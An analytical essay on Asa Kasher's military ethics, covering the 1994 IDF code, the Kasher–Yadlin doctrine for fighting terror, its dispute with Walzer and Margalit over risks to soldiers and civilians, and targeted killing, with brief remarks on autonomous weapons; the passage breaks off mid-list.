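# Asa Kasher on military ethics and autonomous weapons

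## Kasher, the IDF code of ethics and the doctrine for fighting terror, 1994–2006

Asa Kasher, born in Jerusalem in 1940, is an Israeli philosopher and the lead author of the first code of ethics of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). With Amos Yadlin, a general who later headed military intelligence, he also wrote the Kasher–Yadlin doctrine, a set of principles for fighting terror published in 2005 and 2006. He has said little about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. *Killing from afar* (Arkin, 2016) quotes an article in which Kasher puts the burden of proof on those who insist on a human in the loop, a person who must approve each attack, to show that people err less than computers and correct their errors better. He added, with remotely piloted aircraft in mind, that "There is always a person responsible." Beyond that, much of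 what one could attribute to him is inference from his wider ethics of war.

Kasher received his doctorate from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem in 1971 and worked on the philosophy of language before turning to professional ethics, the study of what doctors, officers or police investigators owe others because of their jobs. He is now professor emeritus at Tel Aviv University. He has taught at the IDF's colleges since the late 1970s and was for a long time the only professor who spoke to officers about military ethics, according to *Editor's Notes*, a Jerusalem Post interview with him. His biography at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv lists some 450 papers and ethical documents, codes for the army, the police and the Ministry of Defense, and the Israel Prize for philosophy in 2000.

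Kasher was also on the political left when he got the IDF job. In a hostile essay, *The Spirit of the IDF*, Hauser (1997) described him as a long-time activist in Yesh Gvul, a group that organises conscientious refusal of military service. Hauser also quoted a pamphlet in which Kasher called the war in Lebanon an extreme example of a case for refusing.

### Just war, drones and autonomous weapons

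Just war theory is a centuries-old tradition of argument about when a state may go to war and how its forces may fight. Kasher's military ethics concerns the fighting, and he leaves the decision to go to war and the task of making peace afterwards to governments.

The two main requirements in that part of the theory are distinction and proportionality. Pnina Sharvit-Baruch, a lawyer at INSS whom Arkin interviewed alongside Kasher, gave the usual definitions. Distinction means that forces may aim only at military targets, or at civilian ones that the enemy uses for fighting. Proportionality means that they must not attack even a legitimate target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military benefit. A strike on an ammunition dump that will probably kill one passer-by may pass this test, while a strike on a lone rifleman in a crowded market almost certainly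 fails it. The test depends on what a commander could reasonably expect before the strike. In *Democracy Facing Terrorism*, an essay for the Jerusalem policy institute JCFA, Kasher therefore rejects any attempt to judge proportionality by comparing the number of dead on the two sides.

In the same essay, he explains distinction partly as a bargain in which each side spares the other's civilians. This raises a problem when one side stops keeping the bargain, as he says Hamas has. He answers that Israel adapts its methods to the enemy's conduct but keeps the same principles.

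A drone carries no crew, but a remote operator watches through its sensors and decides whether to fire. In *Dilemmas in the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Siboni and Eshpar (2014) treated such remotely operated craft as one level of autonomy and systems that could run a whole mission on their own as a higher one. They wrote that no military yet had weapons of the higher level. The difference matters for reading Kasher, because an argument that defends killing at a distance does not by itself justify letting a computer choose whom to kill.

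### The 1994 code

The idea of a written code came from Major General Ilan Biran, who admired the US Army's. Ehud Barak, then chief of staff, set up a committee chaired by Kasher, with three serving officers as members: the head of personnel, the chief education officer and the judge advocate-general. They deliberated for a year. The General Staff approved the code, and the IDF sent it to every unit on 26 December 1994. According to Hauser, it contained 34 guiding principles and eleven values, including tenacity, responsibility, discipline, camaraderie, "human life" and "purity of arms".

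Purity of arms (*tohar haneshek*) is much older than the code. In 2026 the Jerusalem Post traced it to the Jewish militias that preceded the state, which had an unwritten rule that fighters keep their weapons clean of innocent blood. Kasher explains it as restraint of force. In his essay for JCFA, he recalls that he proposed both purity of arms and human life as values, presented the draft to Barak, the General Staff and commanders in about 100 units, and no one objected to either. He also maintains that purity of arms restricts soldiers beyond what international law requires.

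A committee appointed in 2000, whose core members included the philosopher Avi Sagi, rewrote the code. Under the new version, soldiers may use force only for their mission and only as far as necessary. They may not use it to harm noncombatants or prisoners, and must do "all in their power" to avoid harming such people's lives, bodies, dignity and property. Under the heading of human life, soldiers are to endanger themselves and their comrades only as far as the mission requires. Khalidi (2010), in *The Most Moral Army in the World*, finds these rules vague and cites the Israeli philosopher Ruth Manor, who saw a contradiction in giving human life "supreme value" and then letting the mission override it.

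A lieutenant who reads the code learns that he must try to spare civilians and should not take needless risks, but not how much risk he should accept to spare them. This is a real gap, even if one should perhaps expect a list of values to be vague.

Hauser, by contrast, objected that the 1994 text had no Jewish or Zionist content, so any democracy's army could adopt it unchanged. He reported that an early draft had included "love of the land", which the committee struck out. The official explanation to officers was that nobody can oblige people to love. Kasher is unlikely to have seen the point about other armies as a criticism, since he and Yadlin later made universality an explicit condition of their doctrine for fighting terror.

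### The doctrine for fighting terror

Yadlin commanded the IDF's National Defense College when the work began. He described the committee that he and Kasher formed in 2003 with field commanders, philosophers and a lawyer in a June 2004 talk, which JCFA published as *Ethical Dilemmas in Fighting Terrorism* (2004). By then Israel had lost over 1,000 people to the Palestinian uprising, many of them to suicide bombers. There was no front line, the attackers wore no uniform, and no state was accountable for them. The committee wanted rules for an officer who knows where a bomb-maker is and that the bomb-maker's neighbours are there too.

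Kasher and Yadlin start by defining an act of terror as one that individuals or organisations carry out, not on behalf of any state, to kill or injure people as members of a particular population. The act must aim to frighten that population into changing its regime, its government or a policy. Kasher and Yadlin exclude states because they think the ordinary ethics of war already covers them. They also exclude guerrilla fighters, whose main purpose is to disrupt military activity. Under this definition, however, the victims of terror may all be soldiers.

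Khalidi objects that this definition leaves out both features that usually make terrorism wrong: deliberately attacking noncombatants and disguising attackers as civilians. Without them, he argues, Kasher and Yadlin cannot show that terror is always impermissible, or that fighting it requires new principles. The objection damages their moral verdict on terror more than their permissions to use force, because those permissions depend on how dangerous a person is, and someone planning to blow up a bus full of soldiers is dangerous under any definition.

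On their account, the prime duty of a democratic state is to defend its citizens effectively against terror, in both the short and long run. A second duty, to respect the human dignity of every person, citizen or not, limits the first. Kasher later distinguished the *right* of self-defence, which one state holds against another, from the *duty* of self-defence, which a government owes its own people. A government may waive a right but not a duty it owes to others, so restraint that leads to citizens' deaths needs justification as much as force does.

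Five conditions then determine whether a military act against terror is necessary:

- Its purpose is to defend citizens from terror.
- Every alternative, doing nothing included, would expose the state's citizens to greater danger.
- The forces keep harm to people not directly involved in terror to a minimum.
- Those in charge weigh what the act contributes to citizens' defence against the collateral damage, the harm to people who are not its target.
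- The same justification would hold for anyone else in a parallel situation.

Soldiers count as citizens in the comparison of dangers. Suppose that an air strike and an arrest by infantry would both stop a bomb-maker, but soldiers would probably die making the arrest. The arrest is then the more dangerous alternative, and the strike can qualify as necessary.

### Who may be attacked

The classical principle of distinction separates combatants from civilians, usually by uniform. Kasher and Yadlin instead use a nine-step scale of direct involvement in terror, ordered by how imminent the danger is. The first three steps are the person who poses an immediate danger, such as the wearer of an explosive belt (b.1), his driver or guide (b.2) and whoever dispatches him (b.3). The next two are the "engineer" who makes the belts (b.4) and the supplier of something essential, such as a pharmacist who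 knowingly sells ingredients or a lender of crucial funds (b.5). The last four are planners (b.6), recruiters (b.7), those who decide to carry out a planned attack (b.8) and those who set general operational policy, for instance by permitting women to act as bombers (b.9).

All nine kinds of people are legitimate targets. Legitimate targets do not include a preacher who praises past bombers, a printer of posters, a donor whose money is not crucial, or a political leader of an organisation with a terrorist arm who takes no part in decisions about attacks. Whether a donor is a legitimate target therefore depends on whether the money is crucial, but the authors give no test for deciding this.

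Officers need "reliable, updated and convincing" evidence to place someone on the scale, though it may be probable rather than certain. Anyone who was directly involved during some period is presumed to remain involved for another half year, or for another period that intelligence professionals set. Yadlin had described a looser standard in 2004, when he said that a man who had sent out ten bombers stayed on the list until he announced his retirement. In the published version, forces who intend to kill someone on the presumption alone must first search thoroughly for evidence against it, and they may not put any bystander at risk. A former bomb-maker alone on a country road is therefore a permissible target for six months, but if he is at home with his family, fresh evidence is needed.

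### The order of duties

When the state cannot protect everyone, Kasher and Yadlin rank the people whose lives it must try to spare:

1. its own citizens who are not in combat (d.1);
2. foreigners not involved in terror who are under its effective control (d.2);
3. its own soldiers in combat (d.3);
4. foreigners not involved in terror who are outside its effective control (d.4);
5. foreigners indirectly involved in terror (d.5);
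6. foreigners directly involved, whose liberty or life the state may take "as required" (d.6).

Effective control means established authority over a territory and the ability to use it. Where Israel has it, police or soldiers can arrest a suspect, and Yadlin said in 2004 that people living there are "almost like our citizens". Where Israel lacks it, Kasher and Yadlin argue, the state did not cause terrorists to be mixed in with their neighbours and has no reason to put its soldiers at greater risk because of it. Their ranking of soldiers (d.3) above uninvolved foreigners (d.4) applies only where Israel lacks effective control. That ranking started the dispute with Michael Walzer and Avishai Margalit in 2009.

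Whether civilians rank above soldiers then depends largely on where effective control ends. Khalidi points out that Israel has occupied the West Bank and Gaza since 1967, and that by Kasher and Yadlin's own account an occupier controls the territory it occupies. In that case most Palestinian civilians belong at d.2, above Israeli soldiers, and the doctrine would forbid much of what people have taken it to allow. Yadlin spoke in 2004 of a Gaza "controlled by the terrorists", when Israel still had troops and settlements there. He evidently meant control street by street, the practical ability to make an arrest. This definition is workable but much narrower than the legal notion of occupation, and it makes the ranking of civilians depend on the army's own account of what it can safely do.

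Critics on the Israeli right rarely give Kasher credit for the ranking. In May 2026, about 30 members of the governing coalition signed a letter from legislator Zvi Sukkot demanding a rewrite of the IDF code. According to The Jerusalem Post, Sukkot accused Kasher of trying to damage the army and wanted the code to put Israeli soldiers' lives ahead of the enemy's. Some twenty years earlier, Kasher had ranked those soldiers' lives above even those of uninvolved foreigners in areas outside Israel's effective control.

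### Weighing harm

To judge proportionality, commanders are to weigh the military benefit against the danger to people who are not directly involved. In assessing the benefit, they are to consider the size of the danger, how deeply the target is involved, how immediate the threat is, how much influence he has on the attack, whether anyone could replace him, and how hard it would be to catch him another time.

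Kasher and Yadlin give four rules of thumb rather than a formula. A high value on one or more of the six makes an immediate act necessary, even if the collateral damage is "similarly high" (h.1). If the benefit is not high, then the less likely it is, the more weight bystanders should get (h.2). If all the benefits are low and bystanders are at risk, the army must wait (h.3). After acts that put bystanders in great danger, the army should try to develop weapons or methods that will lower that danger in future (h.4).

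Read literally, h.1 is very permissive. A minor figure who is merely hard to find would qualify, because a high score on one of the six is enough. The five conditions of necessity still apply and presumably rule such a case out, but the wording is loose where most lives depend on it. Kasher later held that the commander on the spot is usually best equipped to estimate both the military advantage and the collateral damage. The doctrine comes closest to a view on military technology in h.4, which calls for better weapons. That would favour any device that spared bystanders, but it leaves open whether a person or a program should decide to fire.

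Other principles limit these permissions. The army must keep warning people who live near terrorists. It may welcome the deterrent effect of a strike, but only the need to prevent an attack can justify injuring a bystander. Planners must also consider medium- and long-range dangers, though an urgent need to save lives takes precedence. Some members of the committee worried that collateral damage was producing future terrorists. Yadlin replied that it had raised Palestinian support for terror only from 95 to 96 percent. He gave no source for the figures, and support in a population is a poor measure of how many people take up arms.

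### Acting on uncertain intelligence

Intelligence is seldom certain, and Kasher and Yadlin's rules for acting under doubt (B.4) are the most distinctive part of the doctrine. Under these rules, even a low probability matters when lives are at stake. Yadlin's example was a checkpoint that 1,000 people use every day and one terrorist uses every week. Each traveller has about a one in 7,000 chance of being the terrorist, but the soldiers must still check everyone, as quickly and decently as they can.

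The next rule goes further by having officers treat a threat as certain when its probability exceeds a threshold, which "an appropriate authority" sets according to the threat's severity. For example, a 10 percent chance of a bomb that would kill 100 people ordinarily gives an expected loss of ten deaths. If the authority has set the threshold for a bomb of that size at 5 percent, officers must count all 100 deaths, and the harm to bystanders that they may consider proportionate grows accordingly. Where the probability is low or nobody can estimate it, they follow the maximin principle and choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad. They rank outcomes by the order of duties, so the deaths of citizens count as worse than the deaths of foreigners outside the state's control.

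Paul Robinson, a scholar of military ethics, criticised this reasoning in 2008. He saw it as a form of the precautionary principle favoured by environmentalists, which holds that one should act to prevent a harm even when unsure it will happen. He thought the principle a very shaky basis for action because it can just as easily justify inaction. An officer who is unsure whether the house holds a bomb-maker is also unsure how many children it holds, and protecting them as a precaution would mean not firing.

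Kasher and Yadlin published a reply to three earlier commentators alongside their 2005 paper, too early to address Robinson. The doctrine does contain a sort of answer, because its order of duties breaks the tie in favour of the state's own citizens. But that answer rests on the ranking, and precaution adds little to it. Robinson also challenged the ranking, drawing on philosophers such as Robert Goodin who ask what, if anything, is special about compatriots. Kasher defended it by telling The Jerusalem Post that the world divides responsibility among states, with Canada responsible for Canadians and Israel for Israelis. This is a good reason for a state to spend more on protecting its own people. It is a weaker reason for killing other people on a 10 percent chance, because the duty not to kill foreigners does not obviously weaken with distance the way the duty to rescue them does.

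### Morality, law and the doctrine's standing

Kasher and Yadlin derive all of these principles from the duty to defend citizens and from human dignity, not from treaties. They have given several reasons for starting there rather than with existing law. One is that the law suited a different kind of war. Harel (2009), in *Haaretz*, quoted Kasher as saying that the Geneva Conventions were appropriate when one army fought another. Another is that a country should answer to its own standards first. Kasher told *The Jerusalem Post* that Israel accepts some parts of international law and not others, and that what counts in ethics is "what I see when I look in the mirror".

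Yadlin added that law can be too lax, since under the law of war "military necessity justifies almost everything", and that the committee had therefore attached further conditions. This overstates the law, because necessity does not excuse a breach of distinction or proportionality. But his remark shows that the authors thought they were tightening the rules as well as loosening them.

Kasher also expects international law to follow Israel's practice. He told Harel that much of the law is customary, so how enlightened countries behave is decisive, and "What we are doing is becoming the law." But custom becomes law only when states in general follow a practice and accept it as binding, so one country's repeated conduct is not enough. In his later essay for JCFA he was more careful, asking that military doctrines and orders be compatible with international law "appropriately interpreted and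 extended".

The IDF never officially adopted the doctrine, as Kasher and Yadlin (2013) acknowledge in *Determining Norms for Warfare in New Situations*. They place it midway between the abstract values of the code and the rules of engagement for a particular mission, and report that three chiefs of staff expressed support for its principles and that many people regard it as the Israeli doctrine. Harel found that Moshe Ya'alon, chief of staff when the team finished its work, did not make the document binding. Kasher says that Ya'alon and his successors adopted its ideas in principle, and that he himself presented them dozens of times to the army and to the Shin Bet, the internal security service. These reports of approval come from Kasher and Yadlin themselves, and approval in principle commits a general to very little. A soldier in Gaza answered to the code, his orders and the rules of engagement,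 and if the doctrine reached him at all, it was through what his commanders had taken from Kasher's lectures.

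## The dispute with Walzer and Margalit over soldiers' and civilians' lives, 2009–2016

Israel began Operation Cast Lead on 27 December 2008, after eight years of rocket fire from the Gaza Strip. It first struck Hamas and Islamic Jihad from the air, then sent in thousands of soldiers, and declared a ceasefire after 22 days. Ten Israeli soldiers and three Israeli civilians died. More than a thousand Palestinians also died, and most observers agreed that the majority of them were civilians, according to McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*. The doctrine ranks soldiers above uninvolved foreigners outside Israel's effective control. This ranking had been discussed mostly in academic journals, but it now became a public controversy.

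### Kasher's defence of the operation

Kasher's *Operation Cast Lead and the Ethics of Just War* (2009), published that summer in the Israeli journal Azure, defended Israel's conduct. He argued that rocket fire gave Israel a just cause, and that force was the last resort because a blockade, diplomacy and indirect talks had all failed to stop the rockets. Anyone who disagreed, he said, had to name an alternative that would have protected Israelis immediately. He measured the threat by what the rockets could have done, citing one that hit a classroom in Ashkelon on a Saturday and would have killed dozens of children on a school day.

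Kasher declined to judge particular strikes until professional inquiries had established the facts, and thought critics should wait too. This position is reasonable, but he did not quite keep to it. He ended the essay by blaming the deaths of uninvolved Palestinians on "the malicious designs of Hamas", which also judged strikes that nobody had yet investigated.

The most important passage for the dispute describes a building with terrorists and their neighbours inside. The army has warned the neighbours by telephone, loudspeaker and non-lethal fire, but some are still there. It can fire on the building, or it can first send soldiers in to separate the neighbours from the terrorists. Kasher held that where Israel lacks effective control, it has no duty to send soldiers in and is not permitted to do so. He read the phrase "all in their power" in the IDF code as not requiring soldiers to risk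 their own lives, which gave an answer to the lieutenant whom the code had left without guidance.

### The kibbutz at Manara

Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, and Michael Walzer, the American who wrote *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), had already attacked the doctrine in May in *Israel: Civilians and Combatants* (2009). They argued that it weakens the line between combatants and noncombatants, on which just war theory depends. In their view, soldiers are legitimate targets because they have the capacity to injure. Soldiers take on a risk by putting on a uniform, they argued, and should not pass it to people who lack that capacity, "whether they are brothers or others".

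Their main example, which Sloane, in *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality*, sets out in full, is an imagined Hezbollah raid on Manara, a kibbutz beside the Lebanese border. Hezbollah captures it and the IDF has to take it back. The people inside are, in turn:

- Israeli residents, whom Hezbollah uses as shields;
- foreign volunteers who sympathise with Israel;
- foreign protesters who oppose Israel's policies;
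- villagers from South Lebanon, whom Hezbollah has brought in after the residents left.

Margalit and Walzer say that Israel should accept no more harm to the people in the other three cases than it would to its own captured citizens. Their general rule is to fight near the other side's noncombatants "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants". The example is effective because the versions differ only in the citizenship or opinions of the people inside, and neither seems relevant to how carefully a soldier should shoot.

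Kasher and Yadlin replied in The New York Review of Books on 11 June, calling the example a straw man. They argued that Manara is in Israel and so under its effective control, and that in such places their doctrine requires police methods and allows no collateral damage, whoever the hostages are. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army does not control a place it has to attack, and that if Israeli soldiers must take risks for the civilians in Manara, they must also do so for civilians on any other battlefield.

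In a footnote to *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) said that effective control depends on the ability to impose one's will, even through battle, and does not require having already succeeded. This supports their account of Manara but makes Gaza harder to explain. The IDF could impose its will by battle in much of Gaza too, yet Kasher and Yadlin insist that Israel lacks effective control there even during large operations. The difference must then lie in the other half of their definition, established authority. Margalit and Walzer had already dismissed legal jurisdiction as morally irrelevant here, and it is hard to see why it should decide how much danger a family may face from Israeli shells.

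Kasher and Yadlin also argued that Walzer's own book supported their position. The traditional principle of double effect permits an attack on a military target that will foreseeably kill civilians, provided the deaths are neither intended nor disproportionate. Walzer had added that the attacker must try to reduce the deaths, "accepting costs to himself". Kasher and Yadlin replied that a cost need not be a danger, and pointed to the leaflets and more than 150,000 warning calls of Cast Lead. Margalit and Walzer recalled the American "free fire zones" in Vietnam, where some civilians always stayed despite warnings because they were old or sick, were caring for someone who was, feared looters, or had nowhere to go. An army that wants to spare such civilians has to find out whether any are still there, which usually means putting soldiers at risk.

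A further objection was that Margalit and Walzer's rule would abolish double effect. On this argument, a state may not accept collateral damage when it deals with crime at home, so if it must treat everyone as a citizen, it may never accept any, and terrorists who hide among civilians will be safe. But the rule limits collateral damage to what Israel would accept in retaking Manara from an armed militia with Israelis inside, and a government might well accept some deaths there.

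In August the political scientist Shlomo Avineri called it preposterous to expect an army to take as much care of enemy civilians as of the people it is defending. Margalit and Walzer then stated their claim more narrowly. They said that a state owes its own citizens schools, health care and protection against any attack, and owes foreigners none of these. It must protect foreign civilians only when it is itself attacking, and then their nationality makes no difference. This narrower rule is compatible with most of what Kasher says about special duties to citizens.

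The rule still has a flaw. Sloane points out that a North Korean general who would readily sacrifice his own civilians could sacrifice South Korean ones just as readily and satisfy the rule. It needs a minimum standard of care that does not depend on how a government treats its own people. Sloane adds that no army has ever treated both sides' civilians alike, which is a good reason to doubt that states would accept the rule as law but a weaker objection to it as a moral principle.

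### The citizen in uniform

Kasher's own argument for protecting soldiers has four steps:

1. A soldier is a citizen in uniform, and in Israel often a conscript.
2. The state owes that citizen a compelling reason for each danger to which it exposes him.
3. Where it lacks effective control, it is not responsible for separating terrorists from their neighbours, so sparing the neighbours is not such a reason.
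4. Those who fight from among civilians bear the first responsibility for the harm.

The idea of the citizen in uniform is sound in that it rules out treating soldiers as instruments. Kasher and Yadlin are right that an army that uses its own men as cannon fodder does wrong even if it never breaks the laws of war. But McMahan observes that if a soldier's life is as precious as anyone else's, it deserves equal weight, not priority. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, points out that if citizenship is what excuses a soldier from added risk, then, oddly, a foreigner serving in the same army owes the neighbours more care than a citizen does.

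Shmuel Galai argued in a letter to The New York Review of Books that death is an occupational risk for professional soldiers but not for the conscripts and reservists who make up most of the IDF. This bears on what a state may ask of its soldiers, but it does little to justify putting their safety ahead of that of nearby civilians, who did not volunteer for the war either.

All sides agree that the state owes its soldiers reasons, but McMahan denies that this duty can give soldiers permission to harm others. Suppose, he says, that his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even at the expense of bystanders. She does have a duty to protect him, but her instructions do not entitle him to harm anyone he would not be entitled to harm if he were an orphan. If the burdens of defence are too great for a state to force on its own citizens, they are also too great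 to force on foreigners. This seems to me the most damaging objection to Kasher, because it holds even if he is right about everything the state owes its soldiers.

The claim about effective control depends on what a soldier is protecting people from. Luban accepts that an army exists to protect its own citizens, not foreigners, from the enemy. But he holds that protecting people from the army's own fire is a different duty, which everyone owes to everyone. He compares Kasher and Yadlin's view to driving less carefully abroad because the pedestrians are foreigners. His claim concerns only the minimum care owed to everyone, so soldiers may still take heroic risks for their own people alone.

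Luban tests that minimum on a case from Walzer's book. Frank Richards, a soldier in the First World War, had to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. He shouted a warning first in case there were civilians below, which gave any Germans the chance to come out shooting. Luban supposes that shouting gives Richards a 50 percent chance of death or injury if Germans are there, and that silence means certain death or injury for any civilians. If Germans occupy only one cellar in ten, shouting exposes Richards to a 5 percent risk. Luban compares this with the civilians' 100 percent and gets a ratio of 20 to 1. (Discounting the civilians' risk for the one cellar in ten without them gives 18 to 1, a minor difference.) A soldier who stayed silent at that ratio would be valuing the civilians' lives far below his own, though Luban thinks accepting a real 50 percent risk would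 be more than duty requires.

Richards's shout is a difficult case for Kasher and Yadlin. Their doctrine requires soldiers to give such a warning, but they also say no one may require a soldier to accept added danger only to spare civilians, which Richards does by shouting.

### Blame and the attacker's duty

Kasher and Yadlin hold terrorists who hide among their neighbours "first and foremost" responsible for harm to those neighbours. Walzer (2016) entirely agrees in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, but adds that "primary responsibility is not sole responsibility", because soldiers still choose how to attack.

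Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine supports Walzer here. Hezbollah fighters who hid behind hostages in Manara would be as guilty as Hamas fighters who hide behind neighbours in Gaza, yet Kasher and Yadlin allow no collateral damage in Manara. The enemy's guilt therefore cannot lower the attacker's duty in Gaza, and their argument must depend entirely on whether the state has effective control of the territory.

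Blame can also shift from the fighters to the civilians. Kasher and Yadlin ask why a soldier's life should be worth less than that of a neighbour who "chooses not to evacuate", perhaps to guard his property. On 16 January 2009 two tank shells hit the home of Ezzeldeen Abu al-Aish, a Gaza doctor, and killed three of his daughters and a niece. In the same August exchange as Avineri's letter, the historian Zeev Sternhell reported that the defence ministry held the doctor solely responsible because he had ignored warnings to leave. The ministry said that soldiers had seen suspicious figures on the third floor, apparently directing sniper fire from another building. Sternhell asked where the family could have gone when troops treated anyone moving in the streets as an enemy. Even if the father made a mistake, his daughters did not choose to stay.

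Walzer has kept to this view. In an interview with Haaretz (2026) about the later Gaza war, he called Hamas's use of civilians unprecedented but said that an observation unit on a roof did not justify destroying 40 apartments.

### The doctrine's part in the war

Sternhell accused Kasher and Yadlin of providing "ideological cover" for a policy of no casualties among Israeli troops. McMahan was disturbed that their arguments might have helped bring about the killing of hundreds of innocent people. *The Most Moral Army in the World* went further, stating that the army had worked under their code since at least 2005.

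The evidence that Kasher and Yadlin's doctrine directly influenced the tactics is thin, and nobody in the exchange produced an order that came from it. McMahan infers the influence from the two men's positions and from a widespread belief in Israel. Sternhell himself traces the tactics to the Lebanon war of 2006, after which Israeli society would not tolerate another offensive with heavy losses. That motive would have existed without any philosophy. Margalit and Walzer noted that the IDF spokesman's public position in April 2009 was closer to theirs than to Kasher and Yadlin's, although they thought troops had not always followed it. The doctrine may well have made commanders more comfortable with what they already wanted to do.

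### Gaza, Afghanistan and "some risk"

The argument resumed in the journal Philosophia in 2016, two years after a Hebrew version appeared. Walzer had asked how much risk soldiers must take to reduce the risks they impose on civilians, and had drawn on American experience in Afghanistan. His answer was "some risk", as long as it does not endanger the mission.

Kasher and Yadlin rejected the comparison. They argued that American troops in Afghanistan were fighting for the Afghan government and people, which had effective control of some of the areas, whereas the IDF fights in Gaza to defend Israelis and tries to reduce harm to Gazans only because ethics, morality and law oblige it to. Walzer conceded that the analogy was imperfect, but replied that control was exactly what the Americans were fighting over. He also complained that Kasher and Yadlin had described a situation unique in the world,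 so their arguments could serve only Israeli soldiers. That complaint is a little unfair, since they say the doctrine is universal and also covers some periods of the Afghan war.

The contrast may even weaken Kasher and Yadlin's argument. McMahan thinks soldiers in a just war may sometimes shift risk to civilians if the fighting lowers those civilians' overall danger. This might apply to Afghan villagers whom American troops were protecting from the Taliban. By Kasher and Yadlin's own description, the IDF is not fighting for Gazans, so it lacks this reason for asking Gazans to share the risk.

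Kasher and Yadlin object to "some risk" on practical grounds. They argue that a large force cannot let each soldier or brigade commander decide what it means, and that a soldier who asks why he must face danger deserves a clear answer. Walzer replied that philosophers in their offices should not give precise guidance, and that officers must judge whether a risk is acceptable. Kasher and Yadlin cannot consistently object to vagueness, because they rely throughout on proportionality, which is just as imprecise.

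They also deny that they want "zero risk", since soldiers in Gaza face snipers, mines and booby traps in any case. They say the choice is between "justified" and "excessive" risk. Walzer replies that by "excessive" they seem to mean any risk beyond what the mission requires, so the additional risk they allow for civilians' sake is zero. He is right, although "zero risk" is a misleading name for that position. He also answers their list of dangers to soldiers with the casualties of wars from Korea to Gaza, in which civilians faced far greater danger.

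Kasher and Yadlin illustrate a better way with the case of a building in Palestinian Authority territory that has a terrorist and civilians inside. Bombing it would kill the civilians, and sending in infantry would endanger the soldiers. They propose using an armoured tractor to start collapsing the walls, so that the civilians leave and the terrorist surrenders. The solution is sensible, but it avoids the hard choice between soldiers' and civilians' lives by assuming that a tractor is available and will work.

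Walzer thought that proportionality would force Kasher and Yadlin to accept "some risk" to soldiers anyway, because if it rules out the bombing, soldiers must sometimes use a riskier method. Kasher and Yadlin could avoid this by postponing the attack, which they endorse where intelligence suggests another chance will come. They also count lower risk to soldiers as part of the military advantage, so fewer bombings fail the proportionality test. Luban counts it too, but he would not let soldiers save themselves by causing a greater number of civilian deaths.

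By 2016 the two sides agreed on a good deal. Kasher and Yadlin accepted that soldiers must positively intend not to harm civilians, and must use warnings, delay or more precise weapons to reduce the harm even below what proportionality allows. Walzer accepted that the mission limits the risk soldiers must take, and that governments owe their soldiers reasons. He thinks avoiding the killing of innocent people is one of those reasons, but Kasher and Yadlin do not.

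This difference is hard to see in Kasher and Yadlin's own hardest case. Terrorists in a Gaza building are about to fire a missile at the Israeli town of Sderot that could kill some 20 people, and infantry would probably arrive too late. Walzer could also approve an air strike there, since the mission would fail if the commander sent infantry. If the infantry could arrive in time, at a modest added risk to themselves, Walzer would have the commander consider sending them to spare the neighbours, while Kasher and Yadlin would have him keep the soldiers out.

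## From targeted killing to armed drones, 2005–2016

The choice between sending infantry and striking from the air goes back to the second Palestinian uprising, when Israel began regularly using targeted killing, a planned attack by a state on a particular person it considers a threat. In July 2002 Israel dropped a one-ton bomb on the apartment building of Salah Shehada, who led the military wing of Hamas. The bomb killed him and 14 other people, nine of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israelis Kill Hamas Pair in Gaza City*.

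Yadlin "woke up horrified" at the civilian deaths and called Kasher that afternoon to start work on guidelines, according to The New York Sun's *Israel Faces 'Tragic Dilemma' Over Targeted Killing*. They also asked a mathematician for a formula for the acceptable number of civilian deaths per terrorist killed, but the principles they published don't contain one. In the 2004 talk that JCFA published, Yadlin still thought the decision to bomb Shehada was right when commanders made it. Shehada was planning an attack that threatened hundreds of Israelis, and the intelligence about the surrounding buildings turned out to be wrong.

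### Assassination, punishment and prevention

Kasher and Yadlin devoted a paper to the vocabulary, "Assassination and Preventive Killing" (2005). They found that official documents use the word "assassination" without an agreed meaning and usually with disapproval. The American executive order that forbids federal agencies to assassinate anyone does not define the term. In *What's Missing from "Rise and Kill First"*, Kasher (2022) repeats their neutral definition of assassination as killing a prominent person "selectively, intentionally, and for political or religious purposes". Lee Harvey Oswald's shooting of John F. Kennedy fits this definition, but Kasher says the American raid that killed Osama bin Laden does not, because it was an act of national self-defence in a long war.

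Under the doctrine, an army may act against terror only to defend citizens, not to punish, so a man's past attacks matter only as evidence of what he will do next. *Lessons from the Fight against Terrorism* (Yaalon and Ross, 2005) applies a similar distinction to Israel's record. In it, Moshe Yaalon, the chief of staff from 2002 to 2005, says that Israel killed partly to punish after the attack on its athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics, but since April 2002 has killed to pre-empt attacks.

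Leaders are harder to classify, since killing one may both stop the next bombing and remove a politician. Kasher looks at the chain of command and argues that a leader who drives the planning of attacks is as dangerous as any military commander, and that killing him is self-defence. A leader who merely voices a hostile policy is a different case. In his 2022 essay, Kasher calls the first kind of killing "assassination", despite the definition. His argument evidently depends on how dangerous the person is and little on what the killing is called.

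Kasher gives three tests for any targeted killing. The danger must be substantial and immediate, there must be no other way to avert it, such as capture, and the harm to bystanders must be proportionate. He adds that planners should ask whether a successor would carry on, and what losses of agents and intelligence sources the operation would cause.

The test of immediacy is looser than it sounds. Kasher counts the Syrian nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in 2007 as an immediate danger, although it was probably years from producing a weapon, because bombing it once it was operating would have caused tremendous collateral damage. This is a good argument for bombing an empty building early, but applied to a person, it would make a danger "immediate" whenever the attacker might not get another chance to strike, regardless of what the target is planning or when.

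### The judgment of 2006

In December 2006 three judges of the Supreme Court of Israel, led by Aharon Barak, ruled on the policy in *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel*. They treated the conflict between Israel and the terrorist organisations as an international armed conflict. They held that members of these organisations are legally civilians but lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. The court set conditions for attacks instead of approving or banning the policy as a whole: well-founded information about the target, the absence of any less harmful means, proportionate harm to bystanders, and an independent investigation afterwards.

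Kasher saw no contradiction between the court's position and his own work. "We reached the same conclusions", he said a week later in *IDF ethicist*, an interview in The Jerusalem Post. He was right on the main question, because both the court and the doctrine permit killing some people who wear no uniform, and both prefer arrest. Kasher said arrest is preferable because keeping a man alive respects his human dignity and allows interrogators to question him.

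But the two differ in several ways that matter to whoever is on the list:

- The court did not count general financial support as direct participation, while Kasher and Yadlin count a lender of crucial funds.
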